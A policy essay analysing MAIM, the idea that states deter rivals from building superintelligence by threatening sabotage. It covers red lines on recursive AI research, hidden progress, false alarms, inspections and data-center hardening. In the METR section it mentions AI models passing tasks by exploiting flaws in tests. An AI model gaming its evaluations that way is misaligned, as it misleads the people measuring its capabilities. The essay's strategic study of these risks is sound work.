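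Suppose a laboratory's AI systems propose experiments, write and run the code, and draft the conclusions, while people choose the research goals and approve the results. This is not a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because people still take part, but it could bring much of the same acceleration. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about ten times as fast. A limit that only full autonomy crosses would permit this, while one that also covered supervised research might already put leading companies in breach. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

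But the same arithmetic also supports the defenders' case. Once AI systems take over the last tenth, people no longer slow the research, and it can go as fast as the computers allow. Full autonomy may therefore be a real jump in danger rather than one more step in a gradual increase. The jump would be hard to see from abroad. A laboratory could make it by dropping a requirement for human approval, without building anything or buying any chips. It could also keep an employee who approves everything unread, and claim that people were still in charge.

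AI capabilities tend to advance together, as Abecassis points out, so a model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. If the red line is a capability, ordinary commercial development will cross it. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay avoided this problem by calling the recursion an "application" of AI, so that selling a coding model crosses no line but using thousands of copies to do AI research autonomously does.

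This spares the company's customers but leaves rivals very little warning. Abecassis describes an extremely short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The same model can develop ordinary software and build such a weapon. He thinks rivals could not in practice monitor closely enough or respond quickly enough, though that depends partly on how fast a recursion would run.

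Governments could restrict the model instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could in principle check both before anyone used the model. But the rule would probably also ban many commercial programming assistants.

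The test scores might also become outdated, because companies can improve a model after its main training by training it further on particular skills or adding software that lets it plan and use tools. Abecassis notes that even developers cannot entirely foresee these gains, and a foreign government would know less than they do. A limit on use works better here because it applies to what the systems are doing now, however they became able to do it.

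If there were another way to gain a decisive lead, the limit on recursion would also fail Abecassis's condition that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja call recursion the "most plausible path", which leaves open the possibility of others. A state that reached superintelligence with people still supervising the research would not have crossed the line.

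They think MAIM can be worth having even if it doesn't stop superintelligence altogether. If states reserve their most serious threats for especially risky methods, even a rival determined to race has a reason to choose safer ones. This is a good argument for naming recursion as a red line, but it supports a more modest proposal, in which the threat changes how a state pursues superintelligence without necessarily keeping it from getting there first.

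### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means taking something in pieces so small that no single piece justifies a response. In Delaney's example, the United States slowly adds computing capacity and enlarges its training runs, so China never sees a sudden change that would prompt it to intervene. Abecassis expects the speedup AI gives to AI researchers to grow just as smoothly. Nobody needs to plan this, because ordinary commercial progress would look much the same from abroad.

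Suppose that each step adds 2 to the loss China expects from an American lead, and that sabotage would cost China 20. No single step justifies sabotage, but thirty steps add 60 to the expected loss. A government that foresaw all thirty would compare 20 with 60 and act early. But it would be attacking its rival over a step that did almost no harm, because it predicted twenty-nine more. Its allies and its own public might not accept that.

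Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". They also expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If each step toward superintelligence looks harmless and the eventual danger seems implausible, a government may never act.

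Vague red lines can also lead a government to strike too early. After letting many small steps pass, it may decide that it has to draw the line somewhere, and strike over a step that its rival considers routine. The rival never learned of any limit, so it treats the strike as an unprovoked attack.

As in the strike-or-wait model, a government that can use cheap, quiet sabotage is more likely to err by striking too early, while one that can only use missiles is more likely to err by waiting too long.

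### Whether vagueness can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise limits announced in advance. They see deterrence as shaping how a rival perceives risk, which strategic ambiguity can also do. A rival that does not know where the limit lies may stay well short of it. They accept that a limit can be too vague to shape a rival's expectations, and give "AGI" as an example.

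How well ambiguity works depends on how much the deterred state wants to go further. Suppose a state is gradually automating its AI research, and a rival will sabotage the work once automation reaches 60%. If the state knows this, it will stop just short of 60%. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, it must weigh the value of each further percentage point against the chance that this point will provoke an attack. Suppose the state would lose 60 units of value if sabotaged. At 40%, the next point carries a 1 in 40 chance of an attack, an expected loss of 1.5 units. If the state reaches 70% without an attack, only ten points remain in the range, so the chance is 1 in 10 and the expected loss is 6 units.

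A state that gains 1 from each percentage point of automation will stop at 40%, so vagueness restrains it more than a clear line would. But a state that gains 6 from each point, because it fears that falling behind would be permanent, will plan to reach 70%, and its rival will attack at 60%. The first state would have stopped in time if it had known the limit. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure automation so finely, but the example illustrates why past cases of successful ambiguity may not carry over to AI. The deterred state in those cases may have had little to lose by holding back.

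Delaney gives the example of NATO airspace. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that nothing would happen. But Russia does not fall permanently behind by keeping a jet at home. It can also probe with little risk, since it can easily replace a lost drone and learns roughly where the limit is. The border is also precisely defined, so only the response to a violation is uncertain.

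Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of an ambiguous red line is American policy on cyberattacks. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a country gives up little by leaving the grid alone in peacetime, since it can still attack in a war, so it is hard to know how much of the restraint comes from the threat.

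That policy may even work against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as a reason for China to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project. If vague threats deter cyberattacks on power grids, they may also deter cyberattacks on data centers, and MAIM depends on states being willing to launch them.

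American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence, is a closer match in its stakes, since Chinese leaders may well fear losing the island for good. But the United States is vague mainly about how it would respond, while the trigger, a large-scale attack on Taiwan, would be unmistakable. MAIM is nearly the reverse, since its proponents publish a ladder of responses but leave the trigger uncertain.

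Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" constrain people effectively. Taking reasonable care does not make a driver lose everything to one who doesn't, so this example fails the same test. Courts also decide what was reasonable and explain their decisions, which makes the word clearer with use, but no court could do this for rival governments.

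### Talks, mild responses and the demand for inspections

Governments would have to clarify the limits themselves. The talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would cover how each state would respond to specific developments. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests official talks, unofficial talks between experts, and confidence-building measures. Talks could settle some hard cases. For example, American and Chinese officials could ask each other whether research with a human approver counts as a recursion.

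Both states would have reasons to mislead each other. A state that wants to restrain its rival gains by claiming that it would act sooner than it really would, and a state that is racing gains by overstating how closely it supervises its research. Talks can therefore clarify what a red line means more easily than they can establish whether either state is telling the truth.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, an early escalation signals to the rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would reveal its red lines. In the example above, the state that went past 60% would learn of its mistake from a minor disruption. Vague red lines would then be much less dangerous, provided the target noticed the sabotage and understood what it was for.

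Inspections would help more than talks alone, but a rival has to agree to them. Abecassis thinks it is circular to expect the threat of sabotage to secure that agreement, because the threat carries little weight until the state can monitor the red line, and it needs inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the dangerous project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival accepted inspections. Abecassis calls this step seemingly unprecedented. He thinks states have reason to resist it as blackmail, and that any transparency gained this way would need the utmost scrutiny.

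Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone, mainly espionage and sabotage, and later develop into international verification. This would break the circle if states could find even one crude red line that they could monitor without their rival's help. Arnold's *AI Frontiers* commentary gives reasons to doubt that they could monitor progress toward superintelligence itself so easily.

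### Earlier limits on chips and computing power

Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to see, either the production of advanced chips or the concentration of enough computing power in data centers to develop frontier AI. Chip factories and the largest data centers are hard to hide, and governments can define limits on them numerically. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, AI projects are probably quite visible at present because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips.

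A numerical limit on chips would also make salami slicing harder. A state that added a few thousand chips at a time would eventually pass the limit, and everyone could agree that it had. It might still gamble that nobody would fight over a small excess.

A fixed limit on computing power would soon be too high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect continuing progress in hardware and algorithms to make a deterrence regime temporary. Suppose researchers halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a data center just within the limit could do what had once taken eight times as many chips. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth, which would put a state with such a data center in breach even if it had built nothing new.

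Abecassis acknowledges that early limits would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. He reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as implying that states can benefit from safe AI progress while avoiding escalation. His alternative largely gives up that prospect, since it aims to forestall advanced AI development altogether. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals for broad restrictions include plans for ending the agreement because the restrictions mean forgoing benefits. But a government that expects the limits to expire has a reason to prepare for the race that would follow.

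A threat to enforce an early limit is also harder to believe. Few governments would bomb a data center for exceeding a size limit by a tenth when superintelligence might still be years away. Rendall and colleagues think that a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Governments would thus have the strongest reason to enforce the red line that is hardest to monitor, and much less reason to enforce those that are easier to monitor. The remedy may be to punish excess computing power with sanctions or the loss of shared benefits, and to reserve sabotage for a recursion. Abecassis also wants research on combining threats with inducements and assurances that states will share the benefits of AI.

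Hendrycks and Khoja write that even if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the transparency that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier limits with wider safety margins. They regard transparency and verification, backed by the threat of sabotage, as prerequisites for finer restrictions.

The remaining disagreement is largely about what should come first. Abecassis would start with limits that states can see without inspections. This avoids the circle but requires governments to accept slower AI development while the danger still seems remote. Hendrycks and Khoja's order requires less of governments at the start, but if a crisis came before inspections were in place, states would have only vague limits to go by.

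*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, which require less political will than a full agreement. Later they would restrict research and check compliance through inspections, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, so a government that misjudged a limit could expect these before any sabotage of its data centers.

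## Hidden progress and mistaken alarms

Even a clear red line would be useless to a government that could not tell when its rival had crossed it. Such a government might overlook a real bid for dominance or sabotage a project that threatened nobody. In his AI Frontiers commentary, Arnold argues that the United States and China are prone to both mistakes, because the signs of progress easiest to see from abroad are a poor guide to how close a rival is to superintelligence.

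### What a state can see from abroad

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, emphasizes mostly physical signs of AI progress: computing power, chips and data centers. It also mentions softer evidence, such as what a company's scientists are working on. Arnold agrees that intelligence services should follow all of these, but he thinks progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new architectures (the basic designs of AI models) and ways of learning more from less data. Satellites cannot photograph ideas and code, so a foreign state has to learn of these advances from spies, hacked networks or the developers' own publications.

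His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent far less money and used far less hardware than American companies did on their leading models, partly because it had better algorithms. The release startled investors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who had judged the company by its chips would have underestimated it. But the case is weaker evidence that a rival could suddenly become dominant, since R1 brought DeepSeek close to the best American models rather than far past them. The world also found out because DeepSeek published the model, which a government seeking dominance would not do.

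Arnold illustrates both mistakes with the United States as the observer. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials would then start carrying out sabotage plans, and China might retaliate. Or American spies might miss a powerful new architecture, and China would reach superintelligence with nobody trying to stop it. Physical evidence can lead to both errors because the same data center can serve customers or run an intelligence recursion, and a laboratory could switch its chips between the two without any change visible in satellite images.

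Fast AI progress adds to the difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "breakout time" for how long a state needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. A huge training run would give them considerable warning, but they might get almost none if the last step were only a little more training of an existing model. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout time could be very short even with limited computing power.

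Arnold doubts that espionage could keep up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". If a recursion took months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, analysts could check their suspicions several times. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so a government would have to plan without knowing how fast one would be.

The two countries also cannot monitor each other equally well. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralized to some degree, as well as European ones such as France's Mistral. Their number makes them hard to watch, but their security is poor. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder for foreign spies to enter, because the companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish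 their models, which outsiders can then examine.

On this account, China can see American AI progress more clearly than the United States can see China's. China has also been somewhat behind in the race, which gives it more reason to consider sabotage, so the government more tempted to strike would be less likely to do so by mistake. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on American companies remaining easy to spy on, and Arnold sees some signs that their security is improving.

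Espionage that reveals enough to monitor a rival's project usually reveals enough to copy it. A government that finds foreign hackers in a laboratory's network therefore cannot know whether they came to monitor the project, steal from it or prepare to sabotage it. Arnold recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some spying on each other, but that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. He also expects disinformation, since a state that fears sabotage has good reason to appear less advanced than it is. Once its rival suspects this, evidence of slow progress is no longer reassuring.

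### Measuring a model with full access

Better access would not remove all the uncertainty. Abecassis points out that AI developers themselves have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can test the model once it exists, but the results may be hard to interpret.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model completes many of the longer tasks only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its horizon might be 10 hours if testers count those attempts as failures and 200 hours if they count them as successes.

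A model with a 10-hour horizon can do a long day's work about half the time, while one with a 200-hour horizon can do five weeks' work about half the time. A government worried about a recursion would draw very different conclusions from these two invented figures. The testers could run the model and examine the cheating, but a foreign intelligence service might have only a stolen summary that gave one of the figures.

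Measurement problems matter less if the red line concerns how a laboratory uses its models. Thousands of AI systems doing research without human supervision would cross such a line whatever their time horizon. But a government would still want to know how long it had before the rival's lead became decisive, which depends on how capable the systems are.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its analysts watch for a warning sign that appears in 90% of real recursions, such as a sudden shift of computing power from customers to research. The sign also appears in 10% of harmless cases, perhaps because a company is preparing a new product.

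In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a recursion, and the sign would appear in 45 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 harmless cases. An alarm would therefore be right 45 times out of 140, or 32% of the time. If the sign appeared in only 2% of harmless cases, there would be 19 false alarms, and an alarm would be right 70% of the time.

In the strike-or-wait model, a government that expects its window to close quickly has reason to strike once it is 29% sure. It would therefore strike on the 32% alarm, even though that alarm is about twice as likely to be false as true. Its leaders may understand that the project is probably harmless and, without panicking or misreading the evidence, still attack because they think a late strike would fail. If the window stays mostly open, the threshold is 67%, and only the 70% alarm would justify a strike.

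| How often the sign appears in harmless cases | Chance that an alarm is right | Harmless projects struck per 1,000 cases, window closing quickly | Harmless projects struck per 1,000 cases, window mostly open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 32% | 95 | 0 |
| 2% | 70% | 19 | 19 |

Better intelligence can lead to more mistaken strikes. When the sign appears in 20% of harmless cases, the government trusts its alarms too little to strike anyone early. If its analysts cut that rate to 10%, it begins to act on them and hits 95 harmless projects. A government that overrates its intelligence may do even worse. If the true rate were 10% but the government believed it was 2%, it would strike those 95 projects even with the window mostly open.

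A government's prior belief matters just as much. With the 10% false-alarm rate, a government that thought a recursion was 1% likely before an alarm would think it only 8% likely afterward, while one that started at 20% would move to 69%. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether to attack.

Arnold wants states to track more signs, adding algorithms, architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy to the physical ones. How much this would help depends on how a government combines them. Suppose it watches three independent signs, each of which appears in 90% of recursions and 10% of harmless cases. If it treats any one of them as an alarm, it will almost never miss a recursion but will raise an alarm in 27% of harmless cases. If it requires all three, false alarms nearly disappear, but it will miss 27% of recursions. Requiring two of the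 three would keep both errors below 3%. But this assumes the signs are independent, and several of the real ones would tend to appear together. A large new cloud business, for instance, would need chips, energy and engineers at once.

These figures use the earlier model's cost of 20 for a strike. At a cost of 60, even the better alarm would not justify a strike. At a cost of 2, the figure for quiet interference, a government with a closing window could act on its 5% suspicion before its analysts looked for evidence.

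### Whether leaders would act on poor intelligence

Rehman and colleagues expected each side to study the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature sabotage. But Mazarr, one of the three, also argues that the threat is not credible, because he finds it hard to imagine evidence reliable enough to justify starting a war. These arguments conflict, because if leaders will not fight on doubtful evidence, MAIM may fail to deter anyone but will not produce many premature attacks.

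Both can be true of different kinds of sabotage. A state needs much less evidence for quiet interference than for a missile strike, so premature attacks are most likely to be covert. The main risk of war would then be that the victim traces the sabotage and retaliates for what it sees as unprovoked aggression.

Abecassis notes that uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, because they don't want to gamble on unknown risks, or lead them to assume the worst about a rival's intentions. The arithmetic above leaves out these effects because it treats a government that is 32% sure as if it knew that probability exactly.

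Mazarr thinks that caution will prevail because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If so, China assigns a low prior probability to a rival soon gaining a decisive lead, and a noisy alarm would not raise it much. He accepts that this could change if one dramatic threshold appeared.

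Kreps argues, in a volume with colleagues, that a long period of ambiguity before AGI makes miscalculation more likely. Suppose analysts reassess a harmless project every three months, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm within three years is 72%. After a few false alarms, the analysts would probably learn to discount them, which would protect the harmless project but also make the analysts slower to believe a real warning. Gradual progress may therefore make each alarm less frightening but give governments many more chances to be wrong.

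Arnold fears something worse, a spiral in which each side expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks superintelligence is near, believes it would lose if attacked, and concludes that it must attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear again. It is a real danger mainly where AI projects and weapons depend on the same systems, because destroying a separate AI project would not stop the rival from striking back.

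Mistaken sabotage would also weaken deterrence, because a threat restrains a government only if holding back makes it safer. Suppose a government expects a 90% chance of sabotage if it races and a 10% chance if it does not. Restraint then cuts the risk by 80 percentage points. If its rivals' intelligence is so poor that even a harmless project faces a 60% chance of sabotage, restraint cuts the risk by only 30 points, and the government may prefer to race, or at least to hide what it is doing.

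### Whether threats could win inspections

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more optimistic about what states can observe. They consider espionage against AI projects relatively easy and note that the biggest projects are visible from space. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to obtain their information, and that tightening it would take enough time and effort to put a laboratory at a disadvantage to its competitors.

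Arnold already grants that large data centers reveal the scale of a project. The better answer to him is that lax security can let spies read a company's code and internal messages, and so learn about new algorithms as well as chips. That answer holds only while security stays poor, and the people who give it also want to keep terrorists from stealing advanced models. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mutual sabotage largely requires security strong enough to stop non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to monitor projects. It is not obvious that companies could hit that level on purpose, since a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence may also be open to a skilled criminal group.

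Mazarr's alternative has a similar problem. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing and dispersing parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other's AI. This would matter less if both kept the promises not to attack that he also proposes, but those promises would be easier to believe if each could see what the other was doing.

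MAIM is not meant to rely on espionage forever. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, which would let a state check a suspicion before acting on it. Abecassis sees this as circular, and the problem is worst where espionage is poor, because the threat then carries little weight until inspectors are already inside. Hendrycks and Khoja would start from what spies can reveal, so the strength of their answer depends on how right they are about lax security.

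Even a badly informed threat of sabotage can give harmless states a reason to invite inspectors. If a government is not racing but knows that its rival's alarms are often false, inspections can protect it from a mistaken attack. If racing states refuse inspections and harmless ones accept them, the rival can tell them apart before any inspector arrives.

A demand for inspection works well only if most harmless states accept it. Suppose an alarm is right 32% of the time and 90% of racing states would refuse an inspection. If half of harmless states would also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a recursion only to 46%, while an acceptance lowers it to about 9%. If only a tenth of harmless states would refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 81%. Demands for inspection are therefore much more useful once openness is normal, which it may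 not be in the first crisis.

That favors making agreements early, before anyone has a secret project to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines. It cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. Countries negotiated that treaty, so it is a precedent for agreed transparency rather than for transparency won by threatening sabotage. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

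### What inspectors could establish

By late 2026, inspectors at a declared data center could plausibly count its chips and measure its power use. Finding out what the chips were computing would be harder, because inspectors would need code and records that companies regard as their most valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine a project on site and disclose only whether it complied, but they call this speculative. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the picture from verification research since that proposal as "early yet promising."

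Inspectors could probably judge how a laboratory was using its models more easily than how capable the models were. Capability can be hard to determine even for testers who can run the model, because the answer may depend on how they score cheating by the model. Inspectors also could not easily confirm that a state had deleted a dangerous model, since a copy might survive elsewhere. They would see nothing at a site the state had not declared.

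Even imperfect inspections could prevent many mistaken strikes. Of the 140 alarms in the worked example, 95 are false. Suppose inspectors correctly identify 90% of the real recursions and wrongly accuse 10% of the harmless projects. If the government strikes only when inspectors confirm an alarm, it hits about 10 harmless projects instead of 95, and 81% of its strikes are justified. However, it also lets 4 or 5 of the 45 recursions that triggered an alarm continue.

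The inspectors would also have to arrive in time. If two governments needed three months to agree on access and a recursion took two, the suspicious government would have to decide before it had any inspection results.

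## Fear that the chance to stop a rival is running out

By the time a government is sure what its rival is doing, it may no longer be able to stop it, as when inspectors arrive after a recursion has finished. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that early in the nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Nobody attacked, and both countries got the bomb. So governments can let such a chance pass, though in these cases neither rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

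A government that waits could lose its chance to stop a rival if the rival gains a decisive lead or hardens its project, or if the government loses the secret access to the rival's systems that quiet sabotage depends on. Each of these would make later sabotage less likely to work, which in the strike-or-wait model gives the government reason to act on weaker evidence.

### How quickly a rival could pull ahead

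In the worst case, a recursion would finish before anyone abroad could react. Abecassis notes in his MIRI essay that some people find this plausible. He gives no duration, but Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a recursion to take months to years, take him to mean days to weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, roughly the labor of a million researchers. They suppose that this labor speeds up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

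By September 2026 there was some evidence to compare with these guesses. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gathered much of it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to its online summary, Anthropic reported that in August AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" this work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities.

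Neither company has described recursive self-improvement. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. The speed of the rise from 1% to 26% is more alarming than the level, but it is a poor guide to when the figure might reach 100%, because companies probably hand over the easiest work first.

Whether AI progress could keep accelerating on its own is a separate question, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built economic models to answer it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The economists call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if it continues without more human researchers or more computing power. It requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further discovery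 by more than 1%:

direct effect of better algorithms on discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The direct effect is usually well below 1, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. If it were 0.3 and the effect through AI capability added 0.5, the total would be 0.8, and progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and chips. If the effect through AI capability rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself.

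Cunningham and colleagues tested this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capability by combining scores from many AI tests. They calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%, so the loop is currently too weak. But they think it is getting stronger and do not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

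The 9% estimate is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Using different reports could change the estimate by more than the gap between 9% and 15%.

Chan and colleagues are more worried because they consider what would happen after full automation. Dong Jing (董静) describes the calculation in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on their paper. A leading company's existing computers could in theory do the work of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who do such work today. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest a "return to research effort" of about 1.2 to 1.9. At any value above 1, automated research would produce enough progress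 to keep speeding itself up. If similar returns continued after full automation, the pace of progress could reach ten times today's in about a year and a half.

The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research, whereas Chan and colleagues project it to a time when people do none. The disagreement is over whether full automation would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues stress that it might not be, because research also requires experiments, which need chips. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers waiting for the same chips would achieve much less than they could with enough chips for all of them. Chan and colleagues also allow that limited computing power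 or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion.

None of this evidence suggests a recursion lasting days, but it does not rule one out. A government planning today would have more reason to expect one lasting at least a year than one lasting a few weeks.

### Whether a six-month gap is small enough

How much a recursion matters also depends on how far behind the rival is. Wildeford and Delaney put China's lag at six months, a figure that describes 2022 to 2025. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM accepted that a reliably small gap would weaken the motive for sabotage, but thought a recursion could widen the gap.

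The projection reported by Dong allows a rough check. Suppose the leader's pace of progress rises steadily to ten times its old level over 18 months, and the follower starts six months behind. In one case, the follower automates its own research when it reaches the leader's starting point, then accelerates in the same way. In the other, it never automates and continues at the old pace. The lead is measured in years of progress at the old pace.

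| Months since the leader began | Leader's pace | Lead if the follower also automates | Lead if the follower never automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 2.2× | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 12 | 4.6× | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 18 | 10× | 3.5 years | 4.9 years |

The commenter is right that the gap grows even if the follower does everything the leader did, six months later, but it grows slowly at first. A follower that took half a year to discover the recursion would have lost only about three more months of progress.

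If the same acceleration took 18 weeks instead of 18 months, the leader would finish it before a follower six months behind could begin. The follower's fear therefore depends on whether the acceleration would last longer than the gap. An 18-month acceleration would outlast a six-month gap, but both figures are uncertain, and the six-month figure describes a period before companies handed much research to AI.

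A lead in AI research may also take time to become a lead in weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding improvements to AI systems, from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy, and think the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. A four-year lead in training AI models might then be worth much less than a four-year lead in military technology. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI does not bring complete dominance, the losers of the race may eventually catch up.

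The follower can also shorten the gap by stealing the leader's model. The commenter said theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's relative advantage without disabling anything. A follower that stole the leader's latest model at month 12 would close most of the gap at once if it had enough chips to run the model. The option of theft may be the best reason for a worried government to hold off on destructive sabotage, though the leader would probably tighten its security if it discovered the theft.

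According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on their paper, Chan and colleagues think the mere prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke international conflict, even before any state pulls ahead. They propose, among other things, limiting how fast capabilities may grow. Such a limit would give rivals more time, but only if they could see that the leader was keeping to it.

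### How long it takes to harden a project

A government could also lose its chance because the rival's project becomes too hard to reach. The main proposal for protecting a project this way is to build its data centers deep underground, because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and brings the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, an underground one would take 4.5 to 7.5 years.

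An underground datacenter might also be out of date by the time it opened. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small bunker, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Money spent on digging would not buy chips, so a state that hardened its project thoroughly could fall behind one that didn't. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project. These estimates come from people who want to discourage hardening and who do not show how they arrived at them, but it is hard to dispute that building underground is more difficult and expensive. The huge AI campuses that companies have built since, such as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are above ground.

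A government would therefore have years of warning if it noticed the work. It could sabotage the site during construction, or threaten the rival's other assets long before the site opened. It would not need to act as soon as digging began. If a bunker takes five years to build and sabotage would work about as well in the fourth year as in the first, the government would lose almost nothing by waiting three years, and it might learn what the bunker is for.

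Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless warn that "rumors alone can spark fears". A rumor is dangerous because it gives no completion date. Suppose a government believes that sabotage would work 80% of the time now, but only 30% of the time if its rival finished a bunker within the year. In the strike-or-wait model, the government has no reason to hurry if it hears no rumor. If it thinks a rumor of the bunker is 20% likely to be true, it should strike once it is 67% sure that the rival is racing. If it thinks the rumor is 50% likely to be true, the threshold falls to 44%. The rumor may also raise the government's suspicions, as visible precautions would.

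The danger depends on how easily a government could check whether a rumor is true. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. If so, most rumors of secret bunkers should not last long. They also recommend agreements not to build such fortifications, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. An agreement would help most if it allowed inspections of suspicious digging, because otherwise a rumor of cheating could cause the same panic as a rumor of construction.

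A state that fears attack might want to encourage rumors that its AI project is already too well defended to sabotage. The bluff would work only if every rival believed the defenses were complete, since a rival that thought they were unfinished would have a reason to strike before they were done.

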